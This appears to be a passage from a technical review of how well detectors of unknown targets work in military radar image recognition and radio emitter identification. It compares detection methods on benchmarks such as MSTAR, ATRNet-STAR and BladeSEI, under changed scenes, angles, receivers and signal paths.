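These figures understate the problem, because the AUROC for a mixed set of known images is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. If altered images made up half of the known set, softmax's AUROC for distinguishing new classes from altered known images would be about 0.46. An altered image of a known object would then get a higher unknown score than an image of a new object slightly more often than not, as in the snow example.

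Some of those flags were probably useful. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary images and 54.4% once the altered ones were added, so it would have misnamed many of the images that the detectors flagged. The detectors' measured decline would look smaller under the failure-detection convention.

Training the network on randomly altered copies of each picture, a method called AugMix, raised SHE's AUROC on the full-spectrum test from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result for near unknowns. The approach needs no examples of unknown targets, which makes it attractive for military use. But the alterations have to resemble the changes the recognizer will encounter, and adding blur or noise to a radar image taken at 15° can't turn it into one taken at 60°.

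### No method leads everywhere

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether one score performs best across 16 pairings of known and unknown photograph sets. They compared softmax, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before applying softmax. The table counts the pairings in which one method had a higher AUROC than another.

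| Comparison | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis beats softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| ODIN beats softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues argue that Mahalanobis distance does poorly on small training sets because its covariance matrix takes a lot of data to estimate. For a network with 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. The standard MSTAR split has only 3,671 images, fewer than the 5,000 in a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set, so radar engineers usually have too little data for this method.

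Two invented datasets show why the ranking of detectors can reverse even with perfect classifiers. In one, the unknowns lay far from every known example and from the boundary between the two known classes. Softmax confidence was higher for the unknowns than for the knowns, so its AUROC was 0, while a distance score had an AUROC of 1. In the other, the unknowns lay near the boundary and close to a few stray knowns, and the AUROC was 1 for softmax and 0.325 for distance. Engineers can't know which dataset a new tank resembles if they have never seen it.

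Larger comparisons show the same instability. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of near unknowns, a score based on distance to the nearest training images beat softmax on CIFAR-10 (0.906 to 0.880) but lost to it on ImageNet (0.711 to 0.760). ASH, which trims the network's internal signals, did worse than softmax on CIFAR-10 but better on ImageNet.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) argue in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that these reversals follow a pattern. They tested 22 scores on classifiers with different designs and training methods, and used CLIP to sort the unknown datasets into near, middle and far. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best on near unknowns, while scores that use the geometry of the features became stronger as the unknowns grew more distant. On vision transformers,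 most of the best scores measured how poorly the main patterns in the training features can reconstruct a new feature vector. Softmax and similar scores were best at catching known objects that the classifier had misnamed. A target recognizer may therefore need one score to flag unreliable labels and another to flag new vehicles.

They then tried to choose suitable scores without any unknown examples. They used eight measurements of a trained network, which describe how tightly each class's features cluster and how well the class averages line up with the last layer's weights. A predictor fitted to one network design used these measurements to shortlist scores for another. Compared with using the best single score throughout, this reduced the shortfall from the best possible score by 55% for near unknowns and 80% for far ones.

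The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because each shortlist held about eight of the 22 scores and was credited with its best member, which an engineer without unknown examples couldn't identify. Compared with random shortlists of the same length, the predicted ones had a shortfall 36% smaller for near unknowns and 65% smaller for far ones. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also warn that CLIP may be a poor guide to fine distinctions such as those between aircraft variants, so the "near" unknowns in their study may resemble the known classes less than a T-62 resembles a T-72.

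### Radar images flagged despite correct names

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, ran a similar check on radar images at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained 50 networks on simulated SAR images of ten MSTAR vehicles, with heavy random noise added. Adding this noise raised the share of measured validation images that the networks identified correctly from 11–26% to 73–92%. They scored how unfamiliar an image was by the distance from its features to the nearest features in a reference set of noisy simulated images, and set the threshold to accept 99% of that set. The table gives the range across four networks they examined in detail.

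| Test images | Flagged | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, angles close to those in training | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, about 30° depression | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct name |
| Random noise | 100% | No correct name |

Every vehicle in the table was known. The detectors flagged many more simulated images without noise than measured images at similar angles, although the networks identified the vehicles in the simulated images more accurately. The training images all contained noise, so images without it were unfamiliar.

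The flags partly predicted errors. The network that was most accurate on measured images flagged 432 of the 1,345 taken at familiar angles and misnamed 22% of those, compared with 8% of the images it didn't flag. Rejecting all the flagged images would have removed 96 wrong names and 336 right ones, and left 76 wrong names in place. At 30°, the same network flagged 109 of 114 images and named 80% of the flagged ones correctly.

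Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection can't replace a measure of how well the classifier is working. Their test covers changed conditions but no unfamiliar vehicles, and a photograph is very different from the data the classifier was trained on. The results therefore don't show whether a new tank at 15° would have scored higher or lower than a known one at 30°.

### How much the ground contributes

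Recognizers can do worse in a new place partly because they have learned features of the old one. One sign of this is that Shaya's network reached 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR using only the ground in the images. Radar researchers have warned about the problem since 2004. In an earlier study that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues blanked out the ground in MSTAR images, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 27%, when they blanked out the vehicle.

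ATRNet-STAR was meant to be a harder test than MSTAR. Liu and colleagues say that most of MSTAR's public images come from a single location. They imaged ATRNet-STAR's vehicles in five scenes and did not center them in the chips. In the official scene-change test, networks train on two simple scenes and are tested on three cluttered ones, and guessing would score 2.5%. Shaya ran this test with whole chips, with the vehicle blanked out, and with everything blanked out except a square around the vehicle.

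| What the network sees | Accuracy, training scenes | Accuracy, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the surrounding ground raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so the ground had been causing some of the network's errors there. But accuracy was still very low, at 30.8%. Some ground remained visible because the square left unhidden is 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle is only 45 pixels wide. For a vehicle of that size, about two-thirds of the square lies outside the box.

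The fall from 96.8% probably exaggerates the effect of the scene. The images behind that figure came from the same collection as the training set, and Shaya points out that pictures of one vehicle from neighboring directions in that collection are near-duplicates. A network can score well on them by memorizing its training images. Still, official results for comparable networks in the new scenes range from 12.9% to 33.6%, so more than one study found these scenes difficult.

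Pretraining on radar images did not remove the shortcut. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, was four to six points better than Shaya's other network at identifying vehicles from the ground alone, and it scored 16.8% in the new scenes. The two designs rank in the opposite order on whole chips in the official benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show that radar pretraining makes a model worse at handling scene changes.

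Shaya did not compute unknown scores, but features that depend on the ground would make two errors more likely. A new tank on familiar grass could be accepted as known because it would keep many of the features that the network associates with known vehicles, and a T-72 in a factory yard could be rejected as unknown because it would lose them.

### Gaps in the reference library

Radar angle had a similar effect. Shaya gave each network 230 chips per vehicle type and varied only the depression angles in training. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of chips over more angles didn't help. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0% accuracy, training at 30° and 60° gave 71.3%, and training at 15° and 30° gave 63.9%.

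The 9.0% accuracy reported earlier, for ten types with no training images at the test angle, comes from the largest of three angle gaps in the partial-library experiment. At each gap, Shaya varied which ten types lacked those images, so that each of the forty types lacked them once.

| Angle gap | Accuracy if all types lack images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types if the others have them | Missing types' images given the name of a type that has them |
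|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

An overall average would hide much of the difference between target types with and without images. At the 45° gap, the recognizer scored 68.6% on the thirty types with images and almost never named the other ten correctly, but its accuracy across all forty would be about 54%.

Shaya calls the outcome confident misidentification and writes that a library gap doesn't show up as low confidence. The data don't support this, because the paper reports no confidence scores and the networks couldn't answer "unknown". A threshold on energy or feature distance might have caught many of the errors. The missing vehicles were also civilian types that the network had been trained on from another angle, so the correct answer was the vehicle's name rather than "unknown". The experiment shows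 which wrong names a closed-set recognizer gives under these conditions, but the recognizer could respond differently to a tank that isn't in its library.

The proposed safeguard uses the radar's viewing angle, which the aircraft records. Software would compare that angle with the closest one in the library for each candidate type and send the chip to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule would catch the 45° case without an unknown score, but it can't detect a new tank at an angle that the library covers well.

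Recorded conditions can also help set thresholds. In the snow example, suppose snow raises every vehicle's score by 2, including the new tank's. A separate threshold of 3.64 for snowy scenes would accept 95% of the T-72s there and flag 26% of the new tanks, the same rates as without snow. But the engineer would need images of known vehicles in snow to find that threshold, and snow may not raise all scores equally. The type of ground is also harder to record than an angle.

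### The Air Force's missile test

The best-known military example covers both accuracy and confidence. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports what Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said about an experimental program in 2021. The program first used a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", but Simpson said "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

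Simpson blamed the training data. If his account is right, a threshold on the program's confidence would have let most of the errors through. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account can't be used to tell which change caused the errors. The 90% could be the program's average confidence or the share of cases in which its confidence was high. Because the program was supposed to recognize these missiles, the case is a warning about covariate shift and provides no evidence about new types of target.

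### Variants, lookalikes and field modifications

MSTAR allows a modest test of modified vehicles because it includes several versions of some types. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* treats six of MSTAR's ten vehicles as known and four as unknown. It reports results for the standard test, for a changed depression angle and for different versions of known vehicles. The figures below are for the largest training set. The paper's true and false positive rates are interpreted here as the shares of known and unknown targets, respectively, that the recognizer accepted.

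| Test | Knowns accepted | Unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | 97.9% | 0.4% |
| Different depression angle | 97.0% | 8.0% |
| Different versions | 94.6% | 0.9% |

Changing the version increased the share of known vehicles that the recognizer rejected from about 2% to about 5%, which many users could accept. When the angle changed, the recognizer accepted nearly as many known vehicles as before but about twenty times as many unknown ones, an effect the snow example doesn't show. Unfamiliar conditions can therefore make an unknown vehicle look like a known one, as well as make a known vehicle look unknown.

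The angle result may depend on a single type of unknown vehicle. The paper reports five false positive rates for that test, one for each training-set size, and each corresponds to a whole number of images out of 288, the number MSTAR has of a typical vehicle at 30°.

The same paper has encouraging results on lookalikes. In another test, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 were known and the other seven vehicles, including the T-62 and BTR-60, were unknown. The new recognizer accepted 0.4% of the unknowns as known, while OpenMax accepted 20.7%. If the seven unknown types were equally common, the new recognizer accepted at most about 3% of the T-62s, even if all its errors were T-62s. OpenMax could have accepted every T-62.

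Resemblance alone may therefore be manageable when the radar, the angle and the ground stay the same. Results were less favorable on photographs, where near unknowns are also a more varied group. Zhang and colleagues found that softmax scored 0.852 on far unknowns and 0.760 on near ones, while ASH fell from 0.957 to 0.782. The MSTAR comparison with OpenMax also used only standard conditions, so it doesn't show how either method would handle a T-62 on different ground.

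Crews in Ukraine have fitted many tanks with roof cages and improvised armor. These changes are much larger than the differences among MSTAR's vehicle versions, and none of them appear in its images. A 5% rejection rate for 1990s versions of a vehicle therefore can't be used to predict the rate for a T-72 under a large metal frame. Rejecting such a tank would be a false alarm to a user who counts T-72s, but it could help an analyst who tracks changes in enemy equipment. If the modification becomes common, engineers can add images of it to the T-72 class, and the recognizer should then accept it.

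### A result that would settle the dispute

A direct comparison between known vehicles in new scenes and new vehicles in familiar scenes is still missing. ATRNet-STAR could supply a civilian version, since its sandstone scene contains all forty types. Engineers would leave ten types out of training, train on the other thirty in the simple scenes, and set the threshold with known vehicles from those scenes. They would then compare the unknown scores of the ten new types on sandstone with those of the thirty known types in the factory and urban scenes.

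The case for score thresholds would be strong if the new types usually scored higher than the known vehicles in the new scenes and the threshold still accepted most of those known vehicles. If the AUROC were near or below 0.5, as the photograph results suggest it might be, no single threshold on that score could accept most of the known vehicles and also reject most of the new types. The recognizer would need information about the conditions, or features that depend less on them. A military version of the test would have to include a T-72 with field modifications and a close relative such as the T-62, both imaged in the same two places.

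## Do the same findings hold for unknown radar and radio emitters?

A radio signal picks up noise and reflections on its way to the receiver, and the receiver's electronics distort it slightly. A recognizer can learn these effects instead of the emitter, much as networks trained on MSTAR learned the ground around the targets. A further problem specific to emitters is that an operator can deliberately change the signal, sometimes just by loading new software.

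### Three recognition tasks

Engineers use intercepted signals to answer three questions, and "unknown" means something different in each.

| Task | Known classes | An unknown is | Correct answer when a known radar uses an unrecorded mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation recognition | Ways of shaping a pulse, such as a chirp, whose frequency sweeps up or down | A pulse shape missing from training | "Unknown", if the mode has a new pulse shape |
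| Radar type recognition | Types in a threat library | A type with no entry | The name of the type |
| Specific emitter identification | Individual transmitters | A transmitter nobody has recorded, even of a familiar model | The name of that transmitter |

A threat library lists the frequencies, pulse widths and pulse spacings of each radar type's known modes. An unrecorded mode is a covariate shift for a recognizer that uses the library, because the correct label is still the same radar type. The Russian SA-20 that an F-35 failed to identify in 2022 may have been an example. The same mode can be a semantic shift for a modulation recognizer, if the mode's modulation is not one of the recognizer's classes. A new radar can also use a known modulation, so recognizing the modulation doesn't show that the radar is familiar.

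The studies below cover modulations, individual transmitters and drone types, but not radar types from a military threat library. Project Overwatch comes closer to that, but Lockheed Martin published no error rates for it.

### From a pulse to a decision

A receiver shifts the incoming signal to a lower frequency and samples it as pairs of numbers, called I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature). The signal's strength at each moment is √(I² + Q²), and its phase is the angle of the point (I, Q). At 120 million samples per second, a 50-microsecond pulse becomes 6,000 pairs.

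Software then finds the pulses that stand out from the noise and measures their frequency, width and arrival time. Pulses from several emitters usually arrive mixed together, so the software also has to sort them by emitter, which is called de-interleaving. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, warn that this sorting can fail when a radar changes its settings from one pulse to the next, and that a single software-defined radar could imitate several radars at once. If the sorting fails, a recognizer could receive a mixture of pulses from two known radars and flag the mixture as a new radar.

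The recognizer can compare the measurements with a library or pass the I/Q samples to a neural network. Many networks instead take a time-frequency picture, which shows the signal's power at each frequency over time. The remaining steps are the same as for images.

Specific emitter identification relies on small hardware faults. In *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) model four of them: a mismatch between the transmitter's I and Q branches, carrier leakage, a faint stray tone, and distortion from the power amplifier. These faults differ between two transmitters of the same model, but they are tiny compared with the signal.

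### Unknown modulations at different noise levels

*Radar Emitter Signal Intra-Pulse Modulation Open Set Recognition* (2023) lets an existing modulation classifier reject unknown pulses without retraining it. Each known modulation has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, trained only on pulses with that modulation. The classifier assigns a pulse to a known modulation, and that modulation's autoencoder then reconstructs the pulse's time-frequency image. If the reconstruction error is too high, the method labels the pulse "unknown".

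Noise also raises the reconstruction error, because an autoencoder can't compress randomness. The method therefore estimates the signal-to-noise ratio and uses a separate threshold for each noise level. The receiver can measure the noise alone in the gap next to a pulse. If the average power is 1 in the gap and 11 during the pulse, the signal has ten times the power of the noise, which is 10 decibels (dB). If the thresholds were, for example, 0.08 at 0 dB and 0.02 at 10 dB, an error of 0.05 would be normal at 0 dB but suspicious at 10 dB. An image recognizer would need a similar correction for snow, but a camera has no equivalent of the gap between pulses.

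The thresholds come from known pulses alone. In the paper's example, rejecting the 4% of known pulses with the highest errors at each noise level leaves an average accuracy of 95%, and rejecting 20% leaves 80%. The paper tests five mixtures of known and unknown modulations and reports good performance. But it simulated all eleven modulations and assumed the same simple kind of noise that its estimate relies on, while real intercepts also contain reflections and other transmissions. Another weakness is that an autoencoder could in principle rebuild an unfamiliar signal well, as Li and colleagues' image model did with textures.

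The same idea applies to jamming signals, which are meant to disrupt a radar. *Radar Emitter Signal Intra-Pulse Modulation Open Set Recognition* describes two models by Zhou and colleagues that name known types of jamming and separate out unknown ones. After an unknown type is found, the recognizer would have to learn it without getting worse at recognizing the old ones. Learning a new type might be easier here than for the MSTAR vehicles, because engineers who understand a new jamming signal can simulate more examples of it.

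### Drone types and generated unknowns

*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* tested a recognizer on real recordings of 24 types of drone and flight controller, plus background signals. The recognizer correctly named 95.1% of signals from the 20 classes treated as known and flagged 96.1% of signals from the five treated as unknown.

The method combines OpenMax with generated unknowns. One network is trained to produce artificial signals of the known classes, and those that the classifier mislabels become examples of "unknown". Training then updates only the last layer, because changing the features would make the artificial signals too easy to tell from real ones. The artificial examples added little, as in the tests of mixed features on MSTAR: ordinary OpenMax with the same features flagged only 2.2 points fewer unknowns.

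Cleaning the signal made a much larger difference. Drones transmit in bursts, so some slices of a recording contain only background noise. Leaving those slices in reduced the share of unknowns flagged from 96.1% to 65.0%. Accuracy on known signals hardly changed, so testing only the known classes would not have revealed the problem.

Some of the unknowns had names similar to those of known types. The recognizer flagged as unknown 98.8% of signals from the Skydroid T10, although the Skydroid T12 was a known class, and 97.6% of those from the DJI Phantom 3, although the Phantom 4 Pro was known. But products with similar names can use different radio signals. The test also used only one set of five unknowns. It left out recordings from medium and long range, some of which contained little or no signal, so it did not cover the harder case of a drone several kilometers away.

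### When the message hides the transmitter

In *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025), Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues tried to detect new transmitters without labels, even for the known ones. They compared autoencoders with two other ways of learning features. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each signal and trains the network to match them. Deep clustering sorts the features into groups, trains the network to predict the groups, and repeats both steps.

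After training, software divides the features of the training signals into 80 or 200 clusters. It then finds the cluster center nearest to each new signal and labels the signal "unknown" if more than 95% of that cluster's training signals are closer to the center than the new signal is.

The results depended heavily on what the transmitters sent. A received signal is roughly m + r, where m is the message and r is the much smaller effect of the hardware. If two transmitters send the same message, subtracting one signal from the other leaves only r₁ − r₂, the difference between their hardware effects. When the messages differ, the result also includes m₁ − m₂, which is far larger.

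| Messages | Input to the network | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same from every transmitter | I/Q samples | 0.993 |
| Different | I/Q samples | 0.513 |
| Different | Constellation picture | 0.715 |

The constellation picture shows how many samples fall in each cell of a 60-by-60 grid over the plane of I and Q values. It discards the samples' order in time, and therefore most of the message, but keeps distortions that shift or stretch the whole pattern. On the same recordings, using this picture raised the best AUROC from chance level to 0.715, which is still too low for most uses.

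The drop from 0.993 to 0.513 can't be attributed to the messages alone, because the two tests used different datasets, one with six Wi-Fi devices and the other with 16 transmitters. Krasnov and colleagues also reported each network's results from the point in training where it did best on the test data, so all the neural network results are somewhat optimistic. The same-message test was easy, since a simple linear method reached 0.987 on it.

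A radar that keeps changing its waveform should be harder to recognize by its hardware than one that repeats a single pulse. The radars that are hardest to sort by their pulse measurements may therefore also be the hardest to recognize this way.

### A new receiver

In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained recognizers on Wi-Fi signals from one receiver and tested them on signals from another. The test had 114 transmitters, 37 of them known. Each method could also use 20 labeled signals per known transmitter from the new receiver. The table shows the share of unknowns accepted when the threshold accepts 90% of knowns, a slightly easier measure than FPR95.

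| Method | Unknowns accepted, original receiver | Unknowns accepted, new receiver | Knowns named correctly, new receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 25.7% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| DANN with a Weibull fit | 21.2% | 29.7% | 90.1% |
| MeDAE, an autoencoder that groups signals by transmitter | 2.7% | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| CRODA-ST, the study's own method | 2.6% | 4.7% | 90.9% |

Every method accepted more unknown transmitters as known on the new receiver. DANN, which trains features to be the same for both receivers, identified known transmitters almost as accurately as CRODA-ST but accepted six times as many unknown ones. Accuracy on known classes therefore predicted rejection of unknowns poorly here, unlike in Vaze and colleagues' tests on photographs.

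CRODA-ST uses metric learning, which trains a network to place signals from the same transmitter close together in feature space, whichever receiver recorded them. A small side network predicts the receiver from the features, and the main network is trained to make those predictions wrong. Training also keeps the output probabilities steady when the signal changes slightly. In use, the method needs only a threshold on the top softmax probability.

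The labeled signals from the new receiver are essential. Without the parts of the training that use them, accuracy on known transmitters was 14.8%. An armed force could record its own radios on each new receiver, but for an enemy's radars it would need confirmed intercepts, which may be hard to get.

The 4.7% is also the best result in the study. Across ten pairs of receivers, the share of unknown transmitters accepted as known averaged about 13% and reached 28.2%. For the pair that produced the 4.7%, other divisions into known and unknown transmitters gave rates from 7.6% to 16.4%.

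Those figures use a threshold set with known signals from the new receiver. Yao and colleagues also tested a threshold set on the original receiver to accept 80% of known signals. On the new receiver, it accepted 75% of known signals and only 0.75% of unknown ones. The threshold was a softmax probability of about 99.4%, so a signal with the same 99.1% score as the T-72 in the first example would have counted as unknown. That setting might suit a guarded network, where a rejected device can try again, but it would suit a warning receiver less well because a quarter of the signals from known radars would be labeled unknown.

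In a simulation of another radio system, LoRa, changing the receiver reduced accuracy on known transmitters only slightly, from 99.7% to 98.4%, but raised the share of unknown transmitters accepted as known from 2.5% to 12.9%. The pattern was similar for MSTAR vehicles when the radar angle changed.

The evidence on changes between days is weaker. With four labeled and four unlabeled samples from the new receiver, accuracy on known transmitters was 81.5% on the same day and 81.3% on another day. With three labeled and five unlabeled samples, it fell from 78.1% to 74.7%. The test's only measure of rejection is the open-set classification rate, which combines correct naming with rejection. By the paper's formula, this rate can't exceed accuracy on known transmitters. Yet for the other day, with four labeled samples, the paper reports a rate of 82.8% and an accuracy of 81.3%, so at least one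 of these figures doesn't match its stated definition.

### A new signal path

Signals reach a receiver directly and by reflection. Chen and colleagues simulated different mixtures of the two, described by the Rician K-factor, which is the power of the direct signal divided by that of the reflections. At a K-factor of 4 dB, the direct signal has about 2.5 times the power of the reflections, and at −10 dB it has one-tenth of their power.

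They proved that the strength of the received signal fluctuates more, relative to its average, as K falls. Their network uses these fluctuations to estimate the signal path and then rescales and shifts the transmitter's features to compensate. To reject unknown transmitters, it applies thresholds to the Mahalanobis distance, using a separate covariance matrix for each known transmitter. The thresholds accept 95% of the training signals.

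| K-factor | Unknown flagged, 0 dB signal-to-noise | Unknown flagged, 10 dB | Knowns named correctly, 0 dB | Knowns named correctly, 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dB, within the training range | 81.2% | 99.1% | 81.9% | 93.9% |
| −5 dB, outside it | 69.2% | 97.8% | 78.4% | 90.2% |
| −10 dB, far outside it | 70.5% | 96.1% | 71.8% | 85.0% |

The correction helped most in heavy noise. Without it, the same system flagged only 44.3% of the unknown transmitter's signals at a K-factor of 4 dB and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. But the thresholds still drifted, and at a K-factor of −10 dB the system rejected 11.8% of known signals even with little noise, more than twice the intended 5%.

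The test had four known transmitters and one unknown, and the unknown was easy to distinguish. Its I and Q branches differed in gain by 5%, while those of the known transmitters differed by about 1% or less. Chen and colleagues choose one of the method's settings partly by how well the method detects unknown transmitters, so an engineer would need examples of unknowns to choose it the same way.

### BladeSEI

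Researchers lacked public recordings of radar pulses for this work, so White and colleagues at University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) built BladeSEI, a dataset of signals from 12 software-defined radios. They bought the radios as a single batch to keep the hardware differences small. Each radio transmitted a 50-microsecond chirp and a plain 10-microsecond pulse in a chamber that absorbs reflections.

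Four channels of one receiver recorded every pulse through different combinations of antenna and amplifier. The team ran the same recording session on two consecutive days, then recorded the radios again after warming them on a 70 °C hot plate. Researchers can therefore change the channel, day or temperature while keeping the rest of the setup the same.

BladeSEI provides data that could be used to test whether recognizers reject unknown radios, but it does not report such a test. Its recognizers had to choose among all 12 radios, and were trained and tested on one channel and one session. The best network had an F1 score above 0.98 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on the plain pulse and 0.57 on the chirp, and at 0 dB it was close to guessing. The paper leaves performance across channels, days and temperatures to future work.

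An open-set test could train a recognizer on nine of the 12 radios, using one channel on the first day, and set the threshold on the same data. Testing all 12 on another channel the next day would show how many of the three unknown radios the recognizer accepts and how many known ones it rejects. The test would still use one receiver and a chamber without reflections, so the recognizer would probably perform better than in the field.

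### Where radio differs from imagery

Engineers understand how a radio signal forms better than they understand how a tank will look in a new place. They can measure the noise beside a pulse, estimate reflections from changes in signal strength, and adjust the threshold or the features to match. They can also easily simulate thousands of pulses with known settings. These advantages over imagery apply mainly to changes in conditions that the engineers have thought to model, and the difficulty of a simulated unknown depends on its designer's choices.

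An opponent can make a radar harder to recognize by deliberately changing its signal. Changing a tank's appearance requires adding armor or panels, but a software-defined radar can switch to a waveform it has never used before. The user would still want the radar identified by its old name, but a recognizer that learned its earlier waveforms may answer "unknown" or give it another radar's name. Hardware faults could also help identify the radar, since the transmitter stays the same, but Krasnov and colleagues' results suggest that a changed signal can hide those faults.

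Real examples are also scarce. *Radar Emitter Signal Intra-Pulse Modulation Open Set Recognition* notes that many pulse modulations are hard to collect because their main use is military. Researchers have therefore relied on Wi-Fi devices, commercial drones and simulations. BladeSEI has roughly 4,000 pulses per radio for each waveform, channel and session, but they all come from the same 12 transmitters, none of which is an operational radar.

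## What can a test with unknown targets show?

If a test kept three of BladeSEI's 12 radios out of training, its unknown transmitters would all have been bought in one batch. A recognizer that rejected all three might still accept a fourth radio from the same batch, and its success would be only weak evidence that it would reject a radar from another factory.

Testers need images of a vehicle to use it as an unknown, so no test includes a vehicle that an opponent has kept hidden. How much they can infer about a hidden vehicle depends on how they chose the unknowns, when they fixed the threshold, and how many different types they used.

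### Building a set of unknowns

The easiest way to get an unknown target is to leave a known one out of training. There are 210 ways to divide MSTAR's ten vehicles into six known and four unknown types, and the choice affects how hard the test is. The T-62 is hard to detect as unknown if the recognizer was trained on the T-72, and probably easier if testers hold out both. In a random split that holds out the T-62, the T-72 is among the known types two times out of three.

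Researchers often rotate the held-out classes for this reason. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) averages its scores on everyday photographs over five splits, and *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) also gives the standard deviation across five splits. Five random splits of MSTAR would hold out about nine of the ten vehicles at least once. The spread of the five scores shows how much the result depends on the split, but the experiment still includes only ten types. Holding out one vehicle at a time takes ten training runs and gives a separate result for each type, but the held-out vehicle's closest relatives are always among the known classes.

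Testers can also set aside vehicles as confusers. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) sorts the vehicles in a radar test into three groups. Mission targets are the types the recognizer should name. In-library confusers appear in training without their names, so that the network learns to reject them. Out-of-library confusers appear only in the test, so only they show how the recognizer treats a type it has never seen.

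Unknowns also come in grades of difficulty, and success on one grade is weak evidence about another.

| Unknown | Example when the T-72 is known | What a high rejection rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| New variant | A late T-72, if the list has an entry only for the early one | The recognizer notices small differences within one type |
| Lookalike type | A T-62 | It separates tanks of similar shape |
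| Other military type | A ZIL-131 truck | It rejects vehicles unlike those on its list |
| Non-target | A shed or empty ground | It rejects clutter |

Suppose a recognizer rejects 99% of ground patches and 40% of lookalike tanks. On a test with 900 patches and 100 tanks, its overall rejection rate is 93%.

MSTAR tests have included confusers since the early public experiments. In 1998, Timothy Ross and colleagues proposed standard experiments for the public images, based on the Air Force's experience evaluating the program's own recognizer. The best-known version has three targets, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72. *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2005) describes the benchmark as three classes with variants and two confusers. It reports correct classification, false alarms from confusers and false alarms from clutter separately, which is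 more informative than one combined F1 score. *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2007) extends the work to the harder ten-class data, again with variants, confusers and clutter.

### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a number called openness to describe how large a part of a test is unknown. Xiao and colleagues use it for MSTAR in this form:

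openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes ÷ (training classes + test classes) )

A test with six known and four unknown vehicles has six training classes and ten test classes, so its openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%. A test with no unknown classes has an openness of 0.

Papers use different formulas for openness. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) uses 1 − √(known classes ÷ all test classes), while *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) divides the number of unseen classes by the number of all classes. The same MSTAR split can therefore have different openness values in different papers.

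| Split | Scheirer's formula | Known-to-all formula | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 known, 1 unknown | 2.7% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 6 known, 4 unknown | 13.4% | 22.5% | 40% |
| 3 known, 7 unknown | 32.1% | 45.2% | 70% |

None of the formulas accounts for what the classes look like. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) notes that visual similarity between known and unknown classes also affects difficulty. In one of its tests, four non-animal classes, such as ships and trucks, are known and 50 kinds of animal are unknown, which gives an openness of 62.9%. Telling a T-62 from a T-72 in an MSTAR test with an openness of 13.4% could easily be harder than telling a truck from a rabbit. Openness also leaves out the number of images per class and any change in weather, angle or sensor.

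Experiments differ on how much the number of unknown classes affects performance. In *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting*, the performance of three methods changed little as the number of unknown classes rose from 20 to 200. In *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, a plain classifier's accuracy fell rapidly as the number rose from 15 to 85. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. The first study, from 2019, used balanced accuracy, which is meant to stop the larger group from dominating the score, while ordinary accuracy changes with the mix of images.

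Overall accuracy depends on how many of the test images show unknown targets. If a recognizer names 95% of known targets correctly and flags 50% of unknown ones, its overall accuracy is 90.5% when one image in ten shows an unknown and 77% when four in ten do. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021) makes this point about radio transmitters and reports accuracy on known and unseen devices separately.

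### How a test can flatter a detector

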